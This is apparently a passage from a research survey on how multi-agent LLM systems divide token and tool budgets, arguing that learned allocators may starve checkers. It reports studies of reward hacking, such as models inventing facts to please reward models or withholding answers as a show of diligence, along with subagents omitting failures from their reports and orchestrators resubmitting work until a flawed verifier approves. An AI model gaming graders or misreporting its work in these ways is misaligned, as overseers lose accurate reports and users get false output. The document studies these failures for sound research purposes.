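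Using a stronger judge did not make up for the missing evidence. Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 15.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when given only the designs. A much smaller trained judge scored well above that when given evidence from running them.

The fourfold figure counts only the judge's tokens. A scaffold that judges designs can run only the winner, but one that judges executions must run all 16. In practice, the execution evidence would therefore take more than four times the tokens, and the experiment did not test other uses for those tokens.

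### Budget fragmentation

Tool calls come in whole units, and many jobs need several before they produce anything useful. An allocator that divides a limited number of calls among many subtasks can leave each with too few to finish. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) calls this problem budget fragmentation.

The pilot study used questions that require a chain of four facts, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a normal limit of 12 steps. When a planner split a question into four subtasks, each subtask got three steps, just enough to search, read a paragraph and report an answer. If the first search failed, the agent had no step left for another search.

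Runs that executed a plan succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts, compared with 12 of 15 for runs that had the same automatic checks but did not execute a plan. The planned runs also used more steps, averaging 15.6 compared with 10.9, because retries could take a run past the limit.

Fragmentation was only one cause. In one planned run, the second subtask returned the wrong navigator, and the third built on that mistake and returned James Cook. Each answer passed its own check because it was the right type and appeared in the retrieved text. No check compared the subtasks, so extra steps for each subtask might not have exposed the error.

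The pilot consists of 47 runs on five questions with one model, and the comparison between planned and unplanned runs uses only 27 of them. Afoud and Wu report that repeating a question reproduced the earlier result, so there are fewer independent results than runs. They did not vary the number of steps per subtask. The pilot shows how fragmentation can happen, but not how large the effect usually is.

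It also included simple programs that used almost no budget to check whether an answer was present, of the right type and free of tool errors. These checks led to eight of the nine corrections without calling a model, although each retry used steps. A breakdown of token use would not show these checks.

### How well agents track what is left

An agent can't set resources aside for a later check unless it knows how much it has and how much the remaining work will take. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that agents often ignore how much they have. On BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100.

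The Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. The effect was much larger for a coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the agent resolved 55.4% of issues with the tracker and 36.8% without it, using almost the same number of calls in both cases.

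Estimating the remaining work is harder. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget limit, then replayed each run. At every turn, they asked the same model to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible. They tested five models in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, web search, software repair and warehouse management.

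In *BAGEN*, task ability and budget awareness correlated at only about 0.35, which would mean that one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. This figure is only a rough guide, because *BAGEN* applies it to the accuracy of the ranges in one passage and to predictions of success in another, and the warehouse environment has no success rate to correlate.

The direction of the errors was more consistent. Estimates of the remaining budget were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth.

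Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens and expects the work to take 70,000, leaving 30,000 for checking. If the work takes 90,000, only 10,000 remain, so a 29% overrun cuts the checking budget by two thirds. *BAGEN* did not measure checking, but an agent that habitually underestimates its work and checks last would often have fewer tokens for checking than it planned.

The models' predictions were still useful for stopping hopeless runs. Ending a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failures but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

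### Checking as the budget runs down

The Budget Tracker's instructions change what the agent does as its calls run out. With at least 70% of them left, it searches broadly. Between 10% and 30%, it may make one search and open at most one page, either to verify a single critical fact or to finish the answer. Below 10%, it should use a tool only if essential and answer "None" if it is still uncertain and has no usable tool. These rules reduce checking, but it is one of the last activities to stop.

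BATS, the larger system that Liu and colleagues built around the tracker, adds a planner and a self-verification module. When the agent proposes an answer, the module marks each requirement in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. It then accepts the answer, continues the same line of research or switches to another. The remaining budget affects this decision, so the same doubtful answer can lead to more research early in a run and a change of direction later.

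The module makes no searches of its own. It reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls after the scaffold has deleted all but the latest tool result. Keeping the older results didn't improve accuracy on BrowseComp, which was 24.3% with them and 24.6% without them, and it raised the module's cached input from about 76,000 to 171,000 tokens per question. The agent's notes may have preserved the important information, or the module may have made poor use of the fuller record.

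Verification used about 13% of BATS's tokens. In a version that stopped at the first accepted answer, removing verification lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on BrowseComp and by 1.4 and 1.0 points on two smaller benchmarks. If any tool budget runs out before the verifier accepts an answer, BATS submits the latest candidate, even though the verifier has already declined to accept it.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, spread checking through the run instead. Their agent explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree. After each step, the same model acts as a critic and scores how much closer the step has brought the agent to an answer. The agent then chooses which branch to extend, with probability

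$$P(i)=\frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}$$

where $V_i$ is the score of branch $i$ and $r$ is the remaining fraction of the token or tool budget, whichever is lower. With two branches scoring 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the better one 67% of the time at the start, 94% with a quarter of the budget left and 99.9% with a tenth. The critic's scores therefore matter most near the end, when the agent has the least budget left to recover from a bad one.

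With a small open model and 10 tool calls per question, repeated attempts with a vote scored 0.268 on average, while a tree that chose branches at random scored 0.215. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to budget fragmentation. Adding the critic raised the score to 0.309, and adding the budget rule as well raised it to 0.388. The critic used tokens that could have gone to reasoning, but searches made up over 90% of the estimated bill, so a short check could save money overall by preventing a wasted search.

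Even here, the critic never checks the final answer, which gets the score of the branch it came from. If the agent has no answer when it runs out of tool calls or has only 20% of its tokens left, the scaffold makes it answer from the best branch without searching further.

Two other studies suggest that leaving checks until late, or giving them little of the budget, is a disadvantage. In *VerifierBench*, agents used a single budget to explore an environment and to test the verifiers they had written, and most high-effort runs on two kinds of task exhausted it. Eight of the verifiers never passed a complete test on a correct solution, and all eight later rejected every correct case. In the example the paper describes in detail, the budget ran out before the agent could rerun the test. The final evaluation had its own budget, so the shortage did not directly cause those rejections, but it left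 in place faults that further testing might have exposed.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) varied how many of six possible checks an agent could make on memory inherited from earlier work. One of the six was critical.

| Checks allowed | Agent chose the critical one | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

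With a small allowance, the agents made fewer checks and chose them badly. Each extra check raised the chance of covering the critical item by more than the one before (11.7 points, then 24.7, then 47.0). An allocator that adds checks one at a time could therefore again stop too early.

None of these experiments moved the same check earlier or later while holding the budget fixed, so they don't isolate the effect of checking last. Early checks can also miss errors, as the James Cook example shows, because every intermediate answer can pass while the chain as a whole is wrong. Only a check of the assembled work can catch that kind of error, and that check has to come late.

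### What the orchestrator should carry

Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that the main purpose of subagents is to protect the orchestrator's context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session with four subagents working on the same codebase. When Garg asked for a status check, the orchestrator loaded a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and later did so again. The text stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn.

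The orchestrator is the only component that builds up an understanding of the whole session, including why it made earlier decisions. Garg therefore wants file searches, failed attempts and intermediate reasoning to stay with the subagents, which return only what the orchestrator still needs. Tasks that require the same knowledge should go to one subagent, so that several don't each learn the same code. Garg presents this advice as a belief drawn from one incident and gives no count of tokens per call. The claim that the status checks used more tokens than the duplicated work comes from the orchestrator's own account.

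Scaffolds that resend the history process its tokens again with each call, although Garg counts the tokens only once and treats only the crowded context as a lasting problem. A 30,000-token transcript that stays in context for 40 more calls adds 1.2 million input tokens. At the usual discount for cached text, these cost as much as 120,000 uncached tokens.

What a subagent leaves out of its summary is often what a later checker needs. A failed search or a skipped test may appear only in the transcript, even when the subagent reports success. TeamBench showed requirements being lost between planner and worker, and evidence can also be lost when the worker reports its results.

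Stojanovska and colleagues saw this happen in their search experiments. In one run, a website blocked a subagent from opening a page, but the subagent didn't report it, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block. In another, a subagent correctly dated a novel to 2016. The orchestrator received only the answer, without supporting evidence, and rejected it because the year in its own memory was 2022.

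On questions about recent facts, a single agent scored 75%, agents that had to delegate scored 66%, and agents that could choose whether to delegate scored 64%. The delegating systems did worse even though they were allowed up to twice as many searches. Badly worded requests also contributed to the lower scores, and telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little. The questions were short and independent, so the experiment may understate how much a clear context helps in a long session like Garg's.

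The scaffold can keep a transcript out of the orchestrator's context without deleting it. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a system that moves old material into an archive, shows the model a list of its contents and lets it recover the exact text. A separate verifier could read the 30,000-token transcript from such an archive into its own context. If it needed five calls, it would process 150,000 tokens, equivalent to about 42,000 with the cache discount, and the orchestrator would receive only the verdict. An orchestrator that does its own checking must either load the transcript into its own context or trust the summary.

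## The argument that learning starves the checkers

A fixed rule gives checking whatever share its designer chose. An allocator that learns has to work out from scores how much checking is worth, and there is a general argument that it will settle on too little:

1. A learning allocator moves its budget towards whatever raises its measured score, net of cost.
2. The benefit of a check shows up less fully in that score than the benefit of a worker's output.
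3. Further learning does not correct the difference.
4. Checking therefore ends up starved.

The conclusion follows if the three premises hold, but each of them holds for some systems and fails for others.

### Learning follows the score

Some training methods penalize reasoning directly, as De Sabbata and colleagues did for each token. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) adds a penalty for reflection, which includes rechecking. A program counts reflective tokens by matching keywords, and the size of the penalty depends on the problem's complexity. A fixed total budget has a similar effect without a penalty, because tokens used on a check are no longer available for the work.

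A learner has no reason to cut checking if checking uses nothing that the score counts. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a comparable pattern when they trained small language models against reward models, which are networks that score answers in place of human judges. They measured true quality with two stronger reward models. True quality levelled off while the training score kept rising, and between 41% and 66% of the gain in the training score had no matching gain in true quality.

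Neither reward model could distinguish true statements from false ones, but one gave higher scores to confident detail. Models trained with it invented facts about nonexistent laws, towns and companies in 97–100% of tests. Training hardly changed how often models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, which the reward models neither penalised nor rewarded. By the same reasoning, a check whose benefit the score doesn't measure may survive training if it doesn't lower the score, and should decline if it uses tokens that the score counts.

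Models also start with different tendencies. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which an agent can either earn a small reward for itself or give up some reward to make a query that reveals a hazard to another agent. In one version, querying always helped the team, and Malenfant varied the querying agent's share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when the share was just below its break-even point and always queried when it was just above. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so reduced its own payoff, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the other agent's safety. These models were prompted, not trained on the game's payoffs, so the result shows only how some allocators would behave at the start of training.

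### What the score registers

The second premise comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents of such schemes argued that teachers would teach the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

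In a simple version of the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and chooses the amounts that maximise

$$\alpha_1t_1+\alpha_2t_2-C(t_1+t_2)$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the rates of pay, and $C$ is the worker's personal cost of the total effort. An extra hour is equally hard on either task, so the worker does both only if they pay equally. If the employer cannot measure the second task, $\alpha_2$ is zero, and the worker neglects that task entirely whenever the first pays anything.

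Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. This relies on their assumption that people will do some work without an incentive. The nearest equivalent in a scaffold would be to let a fixed rule or a prompted model divide the budget. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI rewards, using the example of a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but would struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers.

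The model implies that a checker gets budget only if the grader registers a large enough share of the harm the checker prevents. Suppose one unit of budget adds 2 points of quality if it goes to the worker and prevents 3 points of harm if it goes to the checker. If the grader registers only a share $s$ of that harm, checking adds $3s$ to the score. The allocator gives the unit to the checker only if $3s>2$, or $s>2/3$. At $s=0.6$, moving the unit from the checker to the worker raises the score by 0.2 and lowers true quality by 1.

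This assumes that the grader registers everything the worker adds. If it registers only a share $w$, the condition becomes $3s>2w$, so when $w=0.6$, $s$ only has to exceed 0.4. Even a grader that misses a lot will therefore starve checking only if it misses a larger share of what checks contribute than of what workers contribute.

Diminishing returns make the effect gradual. In the earlier example with a budget of 1.5, the check's allocation fell from 0.40 to 0.04 when the score reflected only a third of the check's benefit. If the score reflected two thirds, the check would get 0.27.

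Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result for AI agents. They divide quality into separate dimensions, each of which improves with effort at a diminishing rate. An agent acts as if a measured dimension had the weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ and an unmeasured one had the weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $w_i$ is the true weight, $r_i$ is the grader's weight and $\lambda$ is how strongly the grader drives the agent's behaviour. Unmeasured dimensions always lose the largest fraction of their weight, so they never get more than the optimal amount of effort and usually get less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that if an agent optimizes only its score and settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum.

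Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. If every pair of tools can interact in its own way, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 create at least 210. Graders would cover a shrinking fraction of these dimensions unless the effort put into building graders grew just as fast. But this assumes that each dimension needs its own evaluation, whereas one test of the finished product can cover many interactions at once.

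### Errors that an accurate grader would catch

These models assume that the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for effort and produce separate outputs. But a check often improves the same output that the grader scores. If a test exposes a bug and the worker fixes it, the score from good hidden tests reflects the whole benefit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model, too, rewarding the measured task can increase effort on both tasks if effort on one makes the other easier.

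Training on correct answers often produces more checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on task rewards markedly increases how often models reflect on their own reasoning. The second premise therefore applies mainly to errors that the grader misses, such as security holes, untested requirements, and failures under conditions absent from training.

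Malenfant's game shows how unfamiliar conditions can matter. In the episodes used for tuning, the option with the highest visible value was always the hazardous one. Agents that always queried could score at most 0.55, because queries lowered their score and they gave up some rewards. Agents that guessed the hazard correctly could score up to 1.00.

Malenfant tuned prompts for the model Muse Spark 1.1 with GEPA, a program that rewrites instructions to raise a score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, and the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. With the tuned prompts, the model guessed from the link between value and hazard instead of querying. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that link and to zero when he reversed it. With the untuned prompts, the model succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in those two conditions.

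Dropping the queries was correct within the tuning episodes, and a perfectly accurate grader would have marked it correct. The queries were worth making only because the pattern might change, and it never changed in the episodes that were scored. But the same optimiser did not always reduce checking. With one of its three tuned prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 queried every time and succeeded in all the conditions. OLMo3.1-32B, an open model, queried at 98.4% of opportunities and had a 91.1% success rate.

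### Harm after grading, and errors that never happen

A grader also misses harm that appears after grading ends. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who uses the employer's machine. Paying for output encourages the worker to neglect the machine, and the machine's loss of value is hard to measure, so the employer does better to weaken the incentive to produce. If the worker owns the machine, the worker bears that loss, so strong incentives are safer.

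A codebase resembles the machine in that a patch may pass every test today while duplicating logic that makes later patches more likely to fail. A reviewer who sends the patch back for tidying uses tokens now, but the benefit comes after the task is scored. If the allocator were graded on a long series of tasks in the same codebase, some of that later harm would lower its score, much as later harm to a machine falls on its owner.

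Checks can also prevent errors by making the worker more careful. Suppose a worker that trains alongside a checker makes errors in 4% of jobs, and the checker catches half of them. Without the checker, the worker's error rate would eventually drift to 10%. An allocator that switches the checker off for a few runs sees uncaught errors rise from 2% to 4% of jobs, so it credits the checker with a benefit of 2 percentage points. The true benefit is 8 points, but most of it would be lost only after the worker had retrained without the checker. A worker with fixed weights could become more careful in this way only if its context indicated that a check would follow.

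Wang and colleagues' rent-seeking experiment provides some evidence for deterrence. During training, they audited a random fraction of answers and fined those whose scores were too far above their true quality. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20%, while lowering the fine to keep the expected penalty the same, increased the win rate of the models' answers by about 4 points. However, each audit also replaced the flawed training score with a better one, so more frequent audits gave the models more accurate feedback. This could explain part of the gain without deterrence.

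### What a run without a check leaves out

The third premise is that when an agent skips a check and submits its work, nothing in the run shows what the check would have found. If the grader later marks the work wrong, the allocator learns that there was an error, but not whether the checker would have caught it or the worker could have fixed it.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, defines the effect of starting a subagent at a given moment as the expected reward if the orchestrator starts one minus the expected reward if it does not, given the same history up to that point. Zhang points out that a designer cannot determine this difference from ordinary runs unless the orchestrator sometimes takes each option in comparable situations or the designer makes further assumptions. A verifier is often a subagent, so the same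 problem applies to the decision to start one.

Simply comparing checked runs with unchecked ones can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the orchestrator sensibly checks the hard ones more often:

| Tasks | Success without a check | Success with a check | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 92% | 20% |
| Hard | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The check helps on both kinds of task. But overall, checked runs succeed 66.4% of the time and unchecked runs 82.0%, because most checked runs are on hard tasks. An allocator that learned from these averages would estimate that checking lowers the success rate.

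Many training methods avoid this mistake by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same task. The comparison can show whether checking helps only if some attempts include a check and others don't. With eight attempts per task and a 5% chance of checking in each, 66% of tasks have no attempt that includes a check. At a 1% chance, 92% have none. As checking becomes rarer, fewer comparisons can show that it is useful.

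Noise makes small benefits even harder to detect. If a check raised the success rate from 70% to 72%, an experimenter would need about 8,000 runs with the check and 8,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a standard test. Zhang adds that when a whole team shares one final reward, longer runs make it harder to identify what any single decision contributed. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's collection includes an explicit estimate of an individual message's effect.

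A designer can create the missing evidence. Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, sets up episodes that look identical but contain different hidden hazards, so no single guess is right in all of them. It replays each episode with and without the query and credits the query with the smallest improvement it brought across the set. Muse and Opus kept querying after this training and succeeded even when the pattern changed. Some smaller models acquired the information but often failed to use it. The method needs an environment that can restart from the same state, which is easy in a game and harder after an agent has sent an email.

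### A learner that gives up on a useful check

Learners that choose their own evidence tend to have a bias that economists and psychologists call the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed how repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. In an example from *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a diner who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never return to discover the mistake, while a diner who has one good meal at a bad restaurant goes back and finds out.

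In a simple hypothetical case, an allocator chooses between checking and skipping. Each check subtracts 1 point from the score. In 20% of runs it catches an error worth 10 points, and in the rest it finds nothing, so its average net benefit is 1 point. The allocator begins with a fixed number of trial checks, then keeps checking as long as the average result so far is not negative. Skipping always scores zero and provides no evidence about the check.

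| Trial checks | Chance of abandoning the useful check for good |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 50 | 5% |

With five trials, a learner has a 33% chance of catching nothing and stopping immediately. The others that give up do so after a later run of bad luck.

Learners that keep a bad check eventually correct the mistake. Suppose the check caught an error in only 5% of runs, so that it lost half a point on average. About 23% of learners would still catch something in the first five trials and keep checking. After a single early catch, a learner would make 12 more checks on average before its mean score from checking turned negative. Every learner would eventually abandon this check, compared with nearly half for the good one.

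The bias appears even if the learner only samples less instead of stopping completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they don't. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of estimates are negative. If the standard deviation is five times as large, so is the bias. This matters for checking, because a check usually finds nothing but occasionally prevents a large loss.

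Exploration is the standard remedy. Suppose the allocator in the example kept checking a random 5% of runs regardless of its current estimate. If it had caught nothing in its first five trials, it would need between 5 and 13 more checks, on average, to bring its estimate back to zero or above. That would take 100 to 260 runs. Denrell also shows that the bias fades as samples accumulate and reverses if a learner samples more after poor results. A developer who investigates a disappointing checker more closely could therefore end up overrating it. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but the learner then keeps bad options for longer.

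Exploration can restore missing evidence, but it can't make a grader detect more errors. If the score in the example reflected only 40% of the errors that the check caught, the check would appear to gain 0.8 points and lose 1. More exploration would then increase the allocator's confidence in the wrong answer. The hot stove effect and the grader's blind spots starve checkers separately, so a designer who fixes one may still have the other.

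### When learning cuts checks correctly, or buys too many

An allocator may also reduce checking because the worker has improved. If better training cut the proportion of runs with an error that the check could catch from 20% to 8%, the check would gain 0.8 points on average but still use up 1, so the allocator would be right to drop it. But if the worker then moved to unfamiliar tasks and that proportion returned to 20%, an allocator that had stopped checking would have no direct evidence that checks were useful again.

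Much of the checking that reasoning models do can be surplus. Long and colleagues analysed four open models on competition mathematics, using GPT-5 to classify each step. Reflective steps often made up nearly a third of the total or more, and their share was highest on the easiest of the problem sets compared. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks merely confirmed an earlier result.

That figure alone does not prove waste, since a check that uses few tokens may be worthwhile even if it finds an error only one time in ten. Removing some of the checks gives better evidence. Long and colleagues built a collection of past rechecks, recording whether each had corrected anything. When a model began a recheck resembling those that had rarely helped, their system inserted a short instruction to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens while maintaining accuracy. Training on outcomes had apparently left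 these models checking too much.

The amount of checking and the skill of the checker can move in different directions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then asked the models to judge solutions written by another model:

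| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems did little to improve judging in the smallest model and harmed it in the middle one, but helped the largest almost as much as training it to judge did. The models trained to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge averaged 38.4% using 1,152 tokens per problem, while the model trained to solve averaged 38.9% using 4,458.

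Checking can also fall short when a developer trains only the worker. The checker may then remain too weak to justify much budget, in which case giving it little is the correct allocation. TeamBench's gain from removing a poor verifier fits this description. Moving tokens to the checker would not fix the problem, because the mistake is in how the training effort was divided.

Learning can also favour checking for bad reasons. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that judging an answer is easier than producing one and typically earns higher rewards. A model trained on both tasks could therefore collect reward from easy judgments. To discourage this, the LongCat developers emphasised difficult cases and tied the influence of the judging reward to the quality of the solutions.

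The incentive is stronger when a verifier's approval is itself the reward. Suppose a verifier approves wrong work 20% of the time, independently on each submission. An orchestrator that keeps resubmitting a wrong answer has a 67% chance of approval within five attempts. Each attempt counts as resources used for checking, but none improves the answer. The second reward model in the rent-seeking experiment similarly gave higher scores to displays of diligence. One group of models trained against it left 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how the user could look up the answer.

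### Observations that would decide the question

The figures from running systems showed that checking's share of tokens can't settle the question, and a count of reviews can't either. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) point out in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that an approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer read the code or only glanced at the automated tests. They argue that adding more automated signals leads busy human reviewers to inspect the code less. Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements, but it gives a reason to measure the finished work as well as the number of reviews.

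The most direct test is again to move budget from the worker to the checker within a fixed total. With a trained allocator, the experimenter would need to grade the results twice, once with the grader used in training and once with a more thorough one that included later failures and unfamiliar conditions. If the thorough grade rose while the training grade stayed level or fell, the checker was starved and the training grade didn't show it. If both grades rose, the checker was also starved, but because of how the allocator learned. If the thorough grade fell no matter how much budget was moved, the allocator had not starved the checker in that system.

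Repeating the training with one change at a time would help identify the cause. If the second premise is right, a grader that registers more of the harm should increase the share the allocator learns to give to checking. If the third is right, forcing checks on a random fraction of training runs should also increase that share, provided the allocator learns from the results. To measure deterrence, the experimenter would have to retrain the worker without the checker and count the new errors, since switching the checker off for a few runs would miss most of the effect.

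The general claim would be false if trained allocators gave checking at least the optimal amount of resources even when their graders' scores left out much of its benefit. It would gain support if the shortfall in resources for checking grew as experimenters hid more of that benefit from the score, and shrank when they counted it again.

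## Orchestrators trained on reward

Several research groups have trained orchestrators that can choose to allocate resources to checking. Most of the training uses a single numerical reward, given after the final answer, and none of the rewards described here has a separate term for a useful check. The rewards differ mainly in whether they penalize the orchestrator for using more steps, tokens or time.

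### TRINITY: one role at a time

In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small coordinator to direct seven larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The coordinator is Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, with one added layer. That layer takes the model's internal state as input and produces ten scores, one for each of the seven models it can call and one for each of the three roles it can assign them. Training adjusts fewer than 20,000 parameters.

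A run goes as follows:

1. The coordinator reads the question and everything the models have written so far.
2. It picks a model and makes it a thinker, a worker or a verifier. A thinker plans or criticises a partial solution, a worker carries the solution forward, and a verifier either accepts the solution or asks for a revision.
3. The scaffold adds a prompt for that role, calls the model and appends its reply to the record.
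4. If a verifier has accepted the solution, the run ends. Otherwise the coordinator takes another turn, up to a limit of five.

The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. There is no penalty for using turns, so a check can lower the reward only by using up one of the five turns.

Under the stopping rule, only a verifier can end a run early, which makes it useful because extra turns can spoil a correct answer. Suppose a draft is right with probability 0.8 and two turns remain. If each worker turn breaks 5% of correct drafts and repairs 10% of wrong ones, using both turns for workers lowers accuracy to 76.3%. If the coordinator instead uses the first turn for a verifier and calls a worker only after a rejection, even a verifier that approves 95% of correct drafts and half of wrong ones raises accuracy to 80.8%.

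Few systems learn when to stop. Among the works collected up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the stopping decision. TRINITY learns part of it. Its coordinator learns when to call a verifier, but the verifier decides whether the run ends.

Xu and colleagues trained the coordinator with an evolution strategy, a method that compares whole policies. In each round, the program makes about 32 slightly different copies of the coordinator, tries each one 16 times and averages the rewards. It then blends the best copies into the starting point for the next round. The method does not require an estimate of what a particular check contributed, and it can reward the use of two checks that help only in combination.

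The reward signal is also noisy. At a success rate of 70%, an average over 16 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If a change in checking raised the success rate by 2 points, it would take many rounds to detect.

### What the roles were worth

The full system averaged 70.44% on four benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also trained versions with fewer roles:

| Roles available | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MATH-500 | MMLU (general knowledge) | RLPR (general reasoning) | Average |
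|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker, worker, verifier | 61.46 | 88.00 | 91.56 | 40.72 | 70.44 |
| Worker, verifier | 57.80 | 86.20 | 92.75 | 38.00 | 68.69 |
| No roles | 58.28 | 82.00 | 91.64 | 36.15 | 67.02 |

No version kept the thinker and dropped only the verifier, so the table can't isolate the effect of checking. The nearest comparison is between the last two rows, where separating the worker and verifier added 1.67 points on average. Most of that gain came from mathematics, and the version without roles did slightly better on programming. Removing the roles must also have changed how runs ended, because without a verifier there is nothing to accept the answer. The thinker may also criticise a partial solution, so it probably did some of the checking.

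It is unknown how often the trained coordinator called a verifier, because the appendix to *TRINITY* breaks down its choices for each kind of task by model but not by role. The system used few tokens for one that faced no penalty for extra turns. It averaged between 1,200 and 2,853 output tokens per question, depending on the benchmark, while a scaffold that combined the answers of several models used between 5,218 and 21,634. On LiveCodeBench, with no limit on the length of each reply, raising the maximum number of turns from two to six lifted the score from 82.3% to 86.3%, but the extra turns could have gone to any role.

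### Routing collapse

Routing collapse happens when an orchestrator sends nearly all work to one option, whatever the task. A verifier can then receive no work even when using it would have increased the reward.

Xu and colleagues also tried replacing the evolution strategy with random search, which tries unrelated settings of the coordinator and keeps the one with the best average. The resulting coordinator often chose a single model or a single role almost every time. Random search averaged 60.3% over the four benchmarks, about 10 points below the evolution strategy. They don't say which role the coordinator settled on. If it always chose the worker, it would never check anything and would always use all five turns.

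REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed in the opposite way. It learned very little and kept choosing among the seven models almost evenly, averaging 37.0%. All three methods used the same reward and comparable numbers of runs, so the differences between them came from how each method searched, not from the grader's blind spots. The neural router that Zhou and colleagues trained for CoBa, which almost always submitted the first attempt on unfamiliar problems, may have had a similar weakness.

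Orchestrators can be lopsided without any training. *ToolOrchestra*, which presents a method for training an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters, compares the models that different orchestrators called:

| Orchestrator | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 32% | 66% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 73% | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Trained orchestrator | 33% | 33% | 27% | 6% |

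Here training spread the calls more evenly across models. However, each model's share of the calls doesn't show whether those calls were for writing or checking.

An orchestrator can also be right to concentrate on a few models. On LiveCodeBench, TRINITY's coordinator learned to use only the three strongest models, and it did better than any of them alone. A developer needs evidence that another choice would have scored higher before calling such a pattern a collapse. The evolution strategy provided that evidence for random search by scoring higher.

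### Verification in the Conductor's workflows

The clearest sign that training increased checking comes from the Conductor, a research orchestrator at Sakana AI that writes workflows in the same form as the company's commercial Fugu-Ultra. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained it from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. It can use up to five steps per question and the same pool of models as TRINITY.

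The reward is 0 if a program can't read the workflow, 0.5 if the workflow runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. There is no penalty for the number of steps. Training ran for 200 rounds on 960 problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning.

Early in training, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but did not use verification. Near the end, it used planners, asked models to share their reasoning, and added verification and refinement. For programming problems, it often wrote several planning steps followed by implementation and verification, while multiple-choice questions usually got one or two steps. The system averaged 77.27% on seven benchmarks, against 74.78% for GPT-5, the best single model.

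It is less clear whether the Conductor invented these checks. Its prompt contained detailed instructions and examples of the output format, and if one of those examples included a checking step, it would have suggested the idea. But the prompt was there from the start and the checks appeared only later, so the reward at least made them more common. That fits the earlier point that an accurate grader rewards any check that leads to a better final answer.

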